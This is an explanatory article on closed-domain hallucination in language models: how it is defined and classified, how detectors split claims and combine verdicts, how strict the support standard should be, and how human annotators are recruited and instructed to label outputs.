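# Closed-domain hallucination in language models: detecting it and testing detectors against human labels

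## What closed-domain hallucination is

A closed-domain hallucination is content in a language model's output that has no support in the source material the user told the model to rely on. The source may be a news article, a set of policy documents or a book. Such errors matter most when people act on the output without rereading the source. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the examples of a doctor looking for guidance in the medical literature and a lawyer summarizing earlier cases.

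Here is a short source passage, condensed from a BBC article that Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used as their example:

> Zac Goldsmith MP will be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. He took 70% of the 9,227 votes in an online primary. Boris Johnson, the current mayor, steps down next year.

And here is a summary, made up to go wrong in three places:

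> Zac Goldsmith, the current mayor, won the Conservative primary after a recount and will stand in the 2016 London election.

"The current mayor" contradicts the passage, where the mayor is Boris Johnson. The recount is invented, and the passage neither supports it nor rules it out. The year is correct, since London did elect a mayor in 2016, but the passage doesn't mention it. On a strict reading, all of these are closed-domain hallucinations, though many readers and some researchers object to counting the year.

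### Closed domain and open domain

The usual wording comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which says closed-domain hallucination happens when a model is told to use only a given context but "makes up extra information that was not in that context". In an open-domain hallucination, the model "confidently provides false information about the world", with no particular input to check it against. For example, a chatbot might answer a legal question with a court case that never existed.

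Read literally, OpenAI's definition of closed-domain hallucination covers the recount and the year, which add to the context, but not "the current mayor", which misstates it. Metropolitansky and Larson also count contradictions as hallucinations, as does most work on detection.

A checker needs the truth about the world to catch open-domain errors, but to catch closed-domain errors it needs only the source text, which it already has. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mainly argues that a certain kind of open-domain error follows from the statistics of training. It finds no such argument for closed-domain errors, because anyone who can verify an output against the source can also filter out the bad ones, though this assumes a detector that works.

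OpenAI measured closed-domain hallucination before GPT-4, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences. Contractors labeled each output yes or no for hallucination. On tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input, the rate was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. These were internal evaluations, and for the closed-domain part OpenAI used GPT-4 itself as a classifier alongside human raters. Both results are now useful mainly for showing where the vocabulary came from.

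Computer vision researchers used the word "hallucination" earlier, for adding plausible detail to a blurry image of a face, which was the goal and not a fault. By 2017, researchers at Google were using it for machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, which is close to the closed-domain sense. The broad meaning, any confident falsehood from a chatbot, spread through the press after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some researchers dislike the term because it suggests a mind that perceives things, a concern OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. "Unfaithfulness" is a common substitute, and Metropolitansky and Larson treat "faithfulness evaluation" and closed-domain hallucination detection as the same thing.

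### Faithful and factual

An output is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. The year 2016 in the example is factual but unfaithful. If a summary repeats a wrong date from the article, that date is faithful but not factual, and a closed-domain detector should not flag it.

Someone who asks for a summary of a document usually wants to know what the document says. A lawyer reading a summary of the other side's brief is badly served if the model quietly corrects the brief's mistakes. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies this failure, in which models "silently override" the text in front of them. The paper tested models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, by having them summarize a document in one sentence. A judge model was given only the document, the claim it contained and the output.

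Researchers have not always distinguished closed-domain hallucination from falsehood. Ouyang and colleagues defined truthfulness as whether a model's statements about the world are true, but used the closed-domain hallucination rate as one of their two measures of it. By that definition, a true detail such as 2016 should not count against a model, even if the source does not contain it.

Maynez and colleagues tested how often unsupported additions to summaries are true. They took 500 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary from each of four systems and one from the journalist, and had three annotators mark every summary. More than 70% of the systems' summaries contained hallucinated content, as did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists' rate was high because the dataset uses each article's opening sentence as its summary, and that sentence often contains facts that the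 rest of the article doesn't repeat. Annotators then checked the systems' hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google, and found that over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong.

The systems in that study were small and are long obsolete. Current models have far more correct background knowledge, so there is little reason to expect the 90% figure to hold today. Maynez and colleagues accepted true additions that improve a summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this.

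### Entailment, and two ways of sorting the errors

Most researchers define "support" in terms of entailment. One text entails another if a careful reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. If the reader would conclude that the second is false, the texts contradict each other, and if neither conclusion follows, the relation is neutral. The source has to entail the summary, but the reverse isn't required, because a summary is meant to leave things out.

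In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) put this in symbols. D is the document, E is the relevant knowledge about the outside world, s is a sentence of the output, and ⊨ means "entails".

- Supported: D ⊨ s.
- Contradicting: D ⊨ ¬s.
- Fabricated: D entails neither s nor ¬s, and D and E together do not entail s either.
- Out-Dependent: D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.

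Maynez and colleagues sort errors differently, by where the bad material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the source. An extrinsic hallucination brings in material that is not there. Either kind can happen to be factual. Applied to the example, treating each phrase as if it were a sentence of its own, the two schemes line up neatly:

| Words in the summary | Relation to the source | Maynez and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
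|---|---|---|---|
| "the current mayor" | contradiction | intrinsic | Contradicting |
| "after a recount" | neutral | extrinsic | Fabricated |
| "2016" | neutral | extrinsic, factual | Out-Dependent |

Papers do not always define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination the same way. Many papers after Maynez et al. use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for output that the source can neither confirm nor contradict. Maynez and colleagues' own examples don't fit these definitions. One system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which they class as intrinsic because the words come from the article, although their only complaint is that the article does not confirm it. Another system renamed Zac Goldsmith "Nigel", which they class as extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article, even though the article gives him a different first name. Comparing "intrinsic"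 rates between two papers is therefore meaningful only after checking both definitions.

The meaning of "hallucination" varies in the same way. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) defines it as fabricated text with no grounding in the training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats the myth that people use only 10% of their brains has made a factual error but has not hallucinated, because the myth was in its training data.

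### Where the problem arises

Researchers have studied closed-domain hallucination most in summarization. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) attributes this to errors being easier to spot in summaries, because the information comes straight from the given text and needs little interpretation.

Question answering over retrieved passages is probably the more common commercial case. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system picks passages from a document collection that seem relevant to the user's question. The passages and the question go into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from the passages. This is meant to reduce how often the model invents information, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the passages.

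RAG can also fail in ways that a closed-domain detector will not catch. If the search system fetches last year's refund policy and the model repeats it accurately, the customer gets a wrong answer because of the retrieval, even though the model was faithful to the text it was given. If the search misses the relevant passage, the model should decline to answer. If it answers from what it learned in training, that is a closed-domain hallucination even when the answer is right.

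In a multi-step process, a model's intermediate outputs become the input to later steps. For example, a model might summarize a book chapter by chapter and then summarize the summaries. Each step can introduce an error, and later steps may build on it. One process that Metropolitansky and Larson studied produced over 100,000 intermediate outputs. The original source still has to support the final output, and support from an intermediate summary is not enough.

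### What a detector takes in and gives out

The simplest detectors take in the source and the output and return a label, supported or unsupported. Many others return a score, and the user picks a threshold that turns the score into a label. Some detectors evaluate a whole response, while others evaluate a sentence, a span of words or a single claim extracted from the text. For the Goldsmith summary, a response-level detector can only indicate that something is unsupported, while a claim-level detector could label the primary win as supported and the recount as unsupported.

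Most methods compare the output with the source. They need only the text from the generator, so they work on any model's output, even if that model is no longer available. Other methods use signals from the generator itself, such as the probability it assigned to each word or its attention maps, which record how strongly each word drew on earlier parts of the text. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that these methods often cannot run on closed commercial models, which do not expose their internals, and may not be usable for claims extracted from a finished output.

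Using confidence as a signal also has a problem specific to the closed domain. A generator may well give "2016" a high probability because the year is correct, and that confidence would then count in favor of a phrase the source does not support. Methods that look at how much the generator drew on the source are partly meant to avoid this problem.

### Why human labels are the yardstick

The definition of support depends on what a careful reader would conclude, so careful readers' judgments are about the closest measure of it available. Without those judgments, there is no way to tell a good detector from one that only seems sensible.

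Maynez and colleagues' results show that intuition can be badly wrong about which automatic measures detect hallucination. They compared several measures with their annotators' faithfulness labels, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, reached at most 0.197. A classifier trained to recognize entailment reached 0.431. Generating questions from each summary and checking whether the article yielded the same answers seems at least as reasonable as testing for entailment, but it scored 0.044. Human labels were needed to discover that this method was close to useless, though later question-answering methods may do better.

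Annotators make mistakes too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* cites earlier work in which language models found likely errors in benchmark labels and a second round of human annotation substantially changed the results. Labels should therefore be collected with care, but agreement between two detectors is still not evidence that either is right.

### How often recent models do it

Many published hallucination rates are not based on human labels. The company Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard that ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarizing a non-public set of articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a version that uses Vectara's own trained detector to identify hallucinations, so the detector's mistakes affect the reported rates.

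Ding and colleagues had two graduate students label 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Language models wrote the summaries, following a prompt that told them to stick to the passage. About 14% of all the sentences were unfaithful. The rate was about 6% for GPT-5, a model from 2025, 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 29% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

GPT-5's 6% error rate is per sentence. The summaries averaged about five sentences, so if errors fall independently, roughly 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Independence is only an approximation, though Ding and colleagues found that an error in one sentence did little to predict an error in the next. InstructGPT's 21% was a rate per response, so comparing it directly with GPT-5's 6% would make GPT-5 look much better than it should.

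The 6% also excludes sentences like the one containing "2016". Ding and colleagues put another 15% of GPT-5's sentences in a "Not Sure" group. Across the dataset, this group consisted almost entirely of true sentences that need outside knowledge to confirm. Under the strict definition these are also unsupported, so GPT-5's rate rises to about one sentence in five. True additions seem to outnumber false ones by more than two to one. Maynez and colleagues found roughly the opposite in 2020, although they used different articles and units of annotation.

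In specialized material, unsupported additions again look like the main problem. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 summaries of clinical trial records, written by three models, on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the lowest average score of the six categories, at 1.55, while the handling of statistics averaged 2.73. We don't know how far a second annotator would have agreed, but the gap between those two scores is large.

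## Deciding what counts as supported by the source

Before labeling outputs or running a detector, researchers have to decide how much text to judge at once and how much inference from the source to allow. Either choice can change the measured hallucination rate for the same outputs by a factor of three or more.

### Response, sentence, claim or span

Take the passage about Zac Goldsmith again, and suppose a model writes this summary:

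> Boris Johnson is stepping down as mayor of London next year. Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative primary with 70% of the vote after a recount.

Only the recount lacks support. How bad the summary looks depends on the unit.

| Unit | Verdicts | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The whole summary is unsupported | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Sentence | Johnson sentence supported, Goldsmith sentence unsupported | 1 of 2 (50%) |
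| Claim | Supported: Johnson steps down next year, Goldsmith won the primary, he took 70% of the vote. Unsupported: there was a recount | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Span | "after a recount" is unsupported | 3 of 25 words (12%) |

A company deciding whether to send a summary to a customer needs a verdict on the whole response, while an editor who has to fix it would rather know which span is unsupported. Sentences are easy to separate with ordinary software, but they often mix supported and unsupported content. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, checked biographies written by ChatGPT against Wikipedia. The average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences contained both supported and unsupported ones.

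Marking spans works well for additions like the recount, but some errors have no obvious location. If the summary said that Goldsmith won because Johnson was stepping down, the source would support both facts but not the causal link. One annotator might mark "because" and another the whole sentence. Annotators could instead judge the causal link as a separate claim, but someone would have to write that claim first.

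### Turning an output into claims

Min and colleagues broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. InstructGPT drafted the list and human annotators corrected it. The score of a biography *y* is then

f(y) = (facts in y that the knowledge source supports) / (all facts in y)

Every fact has the same weight, so a trivial error lowers the score as much as a serious one. A model can also raise its score by saying less.

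It is also unclear where the splitting should stop. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into one claim per state, or further into claims like "California exists". Adding "There was a Conservative primary" and "London has a mayor" to the Goldsmith list would lower the unsupported share from 25% to 17%, even though the summary is unchanged.

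Their own method, Claimify, does not aim for the smallest possible claims. It takes each sentence through three steps, each using a language model (GPT-4o in their tests):

1. Selection drops sentences with nothing verifiable in them and trims opinion from the rest.
2. Disambiguation asks whether readers would agree on what the sentence means in context. If they wouldn't, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.
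3. Decomposition writes claims that make sense alone, with inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The added context can change whether a checker accepts a claim. Suppose a podcast guest, John Smith, supports government regulation in an episode about electric vehicles. If the extractor writes only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulation of AI and reject the claim, even though it was correct about the podcast.

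Extraction introduces its own errors. On answers from Microsoft Copilot, 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the source text, but they covered only about 88% of the verifiable information. The detector never checks the other 12% or so, so it misses any hallucinations there. VeriScore, an earlier extractor, also reached 99% but covered only 56%. DnD, another earlier extractor, covered 92%, but 11% of its claims did not follow from the text, and a detector could attribute the extractor's mistakes to the generator.

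### What splitting gains and what it breaks

The main argument for splitting claims is that a checker may accept a long claim because most of it is right. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction of the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in its error analysis that the checker tended to accept a multi-part claim on partial evidence when the splitter left it whole.

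Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined the opposite cases, where a checker was right about the whole text and wrong after splitting. They found four kinds of splitting error:

- Omission: the splitter loses a detail or a logical link, such as a cause.
- Ambiguity: a claim contains an unexplained "he" or "this event".
- Over-decomposition: simple facts turn into many redundant pieces.
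- Alteration: the claim no longer means what the text meant.

Omission is probably the most dangerous splitting error for hallucination detection. If the splitter left out the recount, the detector would mark the Goldsmith summary as fully supported.

Splitting tended to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting method raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker on this data, from 54.8% to 56.9%. The same method lowered the balanced accuracy of a stronger checker, from the *MiniCheck* (2024) family, from 80.0% to 71.1%. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker and whole ChatGPT responses as the input, FActScore's method lowered balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%, but VeriScore's coarser splitting raised it to 67.3%.

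Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on text of complexity k. Splitting reduces the complexity from k₀ to k₁, but it brings a combined error E from bad splits and repeated evidence searches, where the unsplit text has only the error e of a single search. The net gain is

A(k₁)(1 − E) − A(k₀)(1 − e)

A strong checker already handles unsplit text well, so splitting the text helps it little and still incurs E. Splitting can help more when the text is longer. In one experiment, using GPT-4o to split single-sentence inputs into nine pieces lowered the F1 score from 0.94 to 0.85, while splitting eight-sentence inputs into three pieces raised it from 0.68 to 0.80.

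Part of E comes from searching Wikipedia or the web separately for every piece. A closed-domain checker with a short source can read the whole source each time, so these losses may overstate the harm splitting does in that setting. *MiniCheck* tests a more similar case because its checkers work from a given document. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance there and multiplied the cost by two to four.

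With long sources, finding the relevant evidence is again a problem. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims into pieces raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on one dataset when each piece came with its own evidence, but lowered it by 5.2 points on another where every piece got the evidence for the whole claim. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes/no questions also made results worse, because some questions led the model away from the central fact.

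VeriTrail, Metropolitansky and Larson's detector, is a sensible compromise. It splits each claim into sub-claims to help find evidence and shows the sub-claims to the judge, but the judge gives its verdict on the whole claim.

### Combining the verdicts

The strictest-label rule, the usual way to combine labels for the parts of a response, gives the whole response the worst of those labels. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this "worst-pooling" in *FaithBench*, a set of human-labeled summaries. Metropolitansky and Larson apply the same logic within a claim. If the source says only that John works at a restaurant, it doesn't support the claim "John works at Mary's favorite restaurant".

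This rule fits the definition of closed-domain hallucination, since a summary with one invented recount does contain a hallucination. But it is not very informative for long outputs. The book summaries in one of VeriTrail's test sets averaged 33 claims, and 14% of them lacked full support. If errors were independent, fewer than one summary in a hundred would be fully supported. Min and colleagues similarly object that the rule gives a score of zero both to a text with two-thirds of its facts supported and to one with a tenth.

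The rule also magnifies detector mistakes. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of supported claims would flag about half of fully faithful 33-claim summaries, again assuming independence.

For this reason Hu and colleagues combine claim scores with a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down strongly, and accept anything above 0.5. This can still miss real errors. If a detector gave the three good Goldsmith claims 0.95 each and the recount claim 0.3, the harmonic mean would be 0.62 and the summary would pass, as it would under a majority vote. *CREDENCE* describes its rule as a majority vote in one place and as the strictest label in another, and these rules give opposite results for a claim with two supported parts and one refuted part.

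For most purposes the best choice is probably to report the strictest-label result for responses alongside the share of unsupported claims.

### How much inference to allow

The other decision is how a claim must relate to the source to count as supported. There are roughly three options, and the Goldsmith passage has an example of each.

- **Explicit statement.** The passage says that Goldsmith took 70% of the votes.
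- **Strong implication.** It never says that he won the primary, but any careful reader would conclude that he did.
- **Inference with background knowledge.** Someone who knows when London votes can work out that the election is in 2016.

Metropolitansky and Larson count a claim as supported if the source strongly implies it, meaning that a careful reader would "naturally infer" it without assumptions or external knowledge. They note in one of their prompts that this standard is weaker than requiring an explicit statement.

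In VeriGray, a dataset of summary sentences labeled by Ding and colleagues, the source explicitly supported 63% of the sentences and implicitly supported another 13%. A further 8% were labeled Out-Dependent because they also needed outside knowledge. Most of the rest were fabrications, and under 1% were ambiguous. The share of supported sentences is therefore 63% if only explicit statements count, 76% if strong implication also counts, and 84% if background knowledge is allowed too.

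It isn't always clear what counts as outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of the language as part of the document, so recognizing a synonym doesn't require outside knowledge. In one of their examples, an article says that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says that he was the youngest to win the Masters. A golf fan would call this a paraphrase, but Ding and colleagues call it Out-Dependent, because other readers would have to look up what the green jacket means. Annotation guidelines need examples like this, since annotators can't settle such cases from a general definition.

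### The label schemes side by side

VeriTrail has three verdicts, Fully Supported, Not Fully Supported and Inconclusive. FaithBench divides hallucinations by how much a reader would mind them. "Unwanted" hallucinations contradict the passage or add something that is neither inferable from it nor factual. "Benign" ones are clear hallucinations that are supported by world knowledge, common sense or reasoning, and that a reader finds acceptable or welcome. "Questionable" covers cases that people would classify differently. A FACTS-style scheme has the labels supported, contradicted, not mentioned and supplementary.

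| Content of the output | VeriTrail | FaithBench | FACTS-style | VeriGray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith "won" the primary | Fully Supported | Consistent | Supported | Implicitly-Supported |
| Goldsmith is "the current mayor" | Not Fully Supported | Unwanted (intrinsic) | Contradicted | Contradicting |
| "after a recount" | Not Fully Supported | Unwanted (extrinsic) | Not mentioned | Fabricated |
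| "2016" | Not Fully Supported | Benign | Supplementary or not mentioned | Out-Dependent |
| A claim that is right on only one fair reading of the source | Inconclusive | Questionable | No label of its own | Ambiguous |

The schemes differ most in how they treat "2016". VeriTrail treats it the same as the invented recount. The names of the FACTS-style labels don't show which additions are supplementary and which are merely not mentioned, so the guidelines have to define the difference. FaithBench's "benign" label depends on whether a reader would welcome the addition, which is a matter of taste. In VeriGray, the label depends on whether outside evidence confirms the sentence, and annotators had to cite a web page.

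Ding and colleagues relabeled some FaithBench sentences to show the difference. One summary dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, though the article said only that it was the prize's 46th year. All the original annotators had called this consistent, but Ding and colleagues called it Out-Dependent.

Model rankings can also change depending on which labels count as hallucinations. FaithBench includes only passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed. In it, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had an unwanted hallucination, which ranked the model fourth of ten. If questionable and benign hallucinations also count, the figure rises to 84% and the model falls to joint seventh. GPT-4o's figure rises from 39% to 66%, and it falls from first to joint second.

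Both FaithBench figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are far above its 3% in VeriGray, although VeriGray took its documents and many of its summaries from FaithBench. Some of the gap arises because VeriGray counts sentences and FaithBench counts summaries. A rate of 3% per sentence is equivalent to about 14% per five-sentence summary. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the labels and from the documents that Ding and colleagues removed, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

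Writing the standard into a judge's prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it. Ding and colleagues gave their definitions to GPT-5 and four other models, and these judges mostly labeled Out-Dependent sentences as faithful. The best system, GPT-5 with access to the annotators' web pages, reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, but that score excludes the Out-Dependent and ambiguous sentences.

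### When medical inference counts as support

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) measured how the hallucination rate changes with the standard for what counts as supported. A language model wrote clinical notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. A judge told to flag anything the conversation didn't directly state found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. A second judge, which accepted any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw, found 9.1%, and human annotators found 10.4%.

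The paper concludes that literal checking wrongly flags clinical reasoning as fabrication. The sample conversation supports this to some extent. A patient describes burning pain after meals and daily ibuprofen use, and the doctor orders a test for ulcer-causing bacteria without naming a diagnosis. A useful note will mention a possible ulcer, but the literal judge flagged it.

But the drop from 35% to 9% does not isolate the effect of allowing inference. The literal judge also flagged "nausea without emesis" when the patient had reported nausea and no vomiting, which means the same thing in medical vocabulary. A judge that accepted strong implications would have passed it. The second judge also had a medical knowledge base and instructions to look for evidence across all sections of the note, so the two judges differed in more than their standard. The second judge's average could also match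 the human average even if it flagged different claims.

The looser judge accepted some things that a careful doctor might not. It passed "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" as standard care, though the doctor never mentioned it. The sample note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, so the model assumed he smoked a pack a day.

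The paper lists two claims that both judges rejected, a family history of colorectal cancer and a sulfonamide allergy, to show that the looser judge still catches real fabrications. Neither claim appears in the sample note as printed, which leaves some doubt about how well that judge handles errors a model makes in ordinary use.

### The case for the strict reading

Other clinical work does the opposite. The annotation prompt in *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarizing clinical notes, forbids using clinical knowledge, plausible inference or prior assumptions, to reduce confirmation bias. An annotator who expects a detail to be true may stop looking for it in the source.

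Readers are least likely to catch inferences that sound right. A doctor who finds a GI referral in last month's note can't tell whether a colleague planned it or a model inferred it. Under a strict standard, the detector flags the referral and someone can decide whether to keep it. A strict standard also depends less on who is judging, since annotators who know different amounts about golf or medicine will disagree about what background knowledge implies.

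Augnito Research objects that penalizing inference could push developers to train it out of their models, leaving notes that are faithful but incomplete. This is a problem if "unsupported" automatically means "bad", but labeling inferences separately mostly solves it.

Sometimes a much looser standard is right. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) expands short summaries of patient events into longer, artificial notes. Its validator accepts added clinical detail if it is consistent with the event, because adding realistic detail is part of the task.

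When it is unclear which standard will be needed, it is better to use fine-grained labels and merge them later. Converting Out-Dependent labels to "unsupported" takes one line of code, but separating true additions from fabrications that share a label requires labeling the data again.

### When the target is factual correctness

A strict standard gives misleading results if the real question is whether an answer is true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied this in open-domain question answering, where benchmarks compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. They define two labels for an answer *a* and a reference *R*, where 1 means hallucinated:

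- Faithfulness: 1 if *a* contains any claim that R does not entail.
- Factual correctness: 1 if *a* contains any claim that R contradicts, or any specific claim that is false.

Both definitions use the strictest-label rule. They differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that is missing from the reference. Only the first definition counts such an answer as a hallucination.

Human annotators labeled 900 answers from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B for factual correctness. Seven judge models then labeled the same answers, once with a faithfulness-style prompt and once with one that asked about factual correctness. The table shows two of the judges on Mistral-7B's 300 answers. Kappa measures agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

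| Judge | Prompt | Kappa | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 0.02 | 144 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 0.62 | 40 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 0.69 | 28 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 0.71 | 24 | 20 |

GPT-5.4 applied the faithfulness prompt literally and did barely better than chance at finding factual errors. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same prompt less literally. Using a stronger model therefore doesn't make up for a badly chosen criterion. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from answers, the false-alarm rate under the faithfulness prompt fell from 53% to 23%, which suggests that true additions caused most of the false alarms. A separate test with GPT-5-mini showed that the difference came from the criterion rather than the prompt's length or structure.

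These false alarms count as errors only because the target was factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is often the right target for summarization and RAG. They did not test the reverse mistake of judging a closed-domain detector against factual-correctness labels. By their definitions, every true addition would be labeled correct, including "2016" and the 8% of VeriGray sentences that are Out-Dependent, so a detector would lose points for correctly flagging them.

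## Having people label the final outputs

After choosing a standard for support, researchers need people to apply it to real outputs. This usually means sampling outputs, finding and training annotators, writing instructions, collecting several votes on each item and settling disagreements. Any of these steps can bias the labels.

The main example is DiverseSumm+, a set of 560 labeled claims that Metropolitansky and Larson built to test VeriTrail. They published their full instructions and most of the numbers needed to judge the result.

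### Sampling the outputs

DiverseSumm+ started from an existing collection of 245 news stories. Each story came with nine or ten articles and some questions that several of the articles answer. Metropolitansky and Larson dropped stories that shared an article with another story, which left 148 stories and 1,479 articles. They also dropped questions that asked for opinions or made no sense out of context, then sampled 20 of the remaining questions, each about a different story.

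GraphRAG then answered the 20 questions from the full set of articles. GraphRAG is a multi-step process in which a model turns documents into a graph of people, things and relationships, and answers questions from summaries of that graph. Claimify split the answers into claims, and Metropolitansky and Larson removed duplicates by hand.

Each question came from a separate story so that an annotator could read ten articles instead of 1,479, because most of the evidence for a claim should be in that story's own articles.

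A random sample of a good model's outputs contains few errors, and labeling a supported claim takes as much work as labeling an unsupported one. Many researchers therefore pick outputs that are likely to be wrong. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built the question-answering dataset TRIVIA+ by keeping questions on which their largest model's answer shared almost no words with the reference answer (a ROUGE score below 0.1). Such a filter may miss subtle errors in answers that otherwise match the reference. Chen and colleagues found that detectors did about equally well on two groups of answers with different amounts of overlap, but both groups had ROUGE scores below 0.1, so the comparison doesn't show how detectors do on answers closer to the reference.

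In *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026) used GPT-4o to find news articles where at least one of three models' summaries seemed unfaithful. People then labeled all three summaries of each article. This is better than labeling only the suspicious summaries, because annotators can find errors that GPT-4o missed. But with any such filter, the share of unsupported items no longer measures how often the generators hallucinate.

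### Finding and training annotators

Metropolitansky and Larson recruited labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. As a test, candidates labeled 42 claims from one question, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Six people finished the test, and the researchers hired four of them at $15–20 an hour. The four labeled the claims from the other 19 questions in two batches over five days, and received detailed feedback after the test and after the first batch.

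A screening test removes careless annotators, but it also selects people who agree with the researchers. If the researchers interpret their own standard too loosely, the annotators they keep probably will too, and high agreement among those annotators won't reveal the problem.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) hired annotators for *RAGTruth* through a vendor at $25 an hour. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar fields, and they marked unsupported spans in nearly 18,000 responses from six models. Most of the 11 annotators Bao and colleagues used for FaithBench were specialists in hallucination detection, and about half had published on the subject at major conferences.

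The FaithBench annotators were experts, but when they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. A pilot run also revealed problems that had little to do with hallucination, and finding them in 30 samples took much less work than finding them in 800 would have. Many passages used European sports terms that the annotators didn't know, and others contradicted themselves because of the way their original compilers had put them together. Bao and colleagues removed such passages, and later removed others that contained stray captions or advertisements.

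### Writing the instructions

The DiverseSumm+ annotators had to judge each claim from the articles alone, even if they knew it was true. They tested for support by asking themselves whether they would be comfortable saying "According to the news articles", followed by the claim.

They began by listing everything that must be true for the claim to be true. One example in the instructions is "As of 2021, India overtook China as the country with the largest population". This has three parts: India became the largest, this had happened as of 2021, and China was the largest before. The annotator then went down a list of labels and took the first that applied:

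1. All parts are supported.
2. At least one part is refuted.
3. The evidence conflicts, with no clear resolution.
4. The evidence is insufficient.

Annotators used a fifth label for claims they didn't understand. The India claim gets label 2 if the articles date the change to 2022, and label 4 if they give no date. Without a fixed order, two people who agreed about every part of a claim could still choose different labels for the whole. Metropolitansky and Larson later merged labels 2 and 4 into "Not Fully Supported".

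For the first three labels, annotators had to paste in a quote from the articles, which lets someone else check the verdict in seconds. An "insufficient evidence" verdict has nothing to quote, so it depends entirely on how thoroughly the annotator searched. This is unfortunate because invented material is common. In RAGTruth, additions with no basis in the source far outnumbered contradictions.

Metropolitansky and Larson also let annotators mark any label as uncertain and promised not to penalize them for it. The TRIVIA+ annotators instead rated difficulty on three levels. The highest was for text that remained hard to understand after careful study and to which several labels could apply.

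Small differences in instructions can change the labels. When two labels seemed equally good, TRIVIA+ annotators had to choose "Contradicted" over the others and "Not Mentioned" over "Supported", so ties counted against the generator. DiverseSumm+ annotators instead chose the label they leaned toward and marked the claim as uncertain. If two articles disagreed, TRIVIA+ annotators could consider which was more authoritative, but the DiverseSumm+ instructions prohibited this.

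### Taking several votes

Chen and colleagues measured how much a second vote helps. After two rounds of training, their 18 annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed.

Suppose two people are each right 77% of the time on a yes/no question and make mistakes independently. Both will be right on 59% of items and both wrong on 5%, so they should be right on 92% of the items they agree on. With four labels to choose from, as in TRIVIA+, matching mistakes should be even rarer. The measured 89% is lower, which suggests that annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

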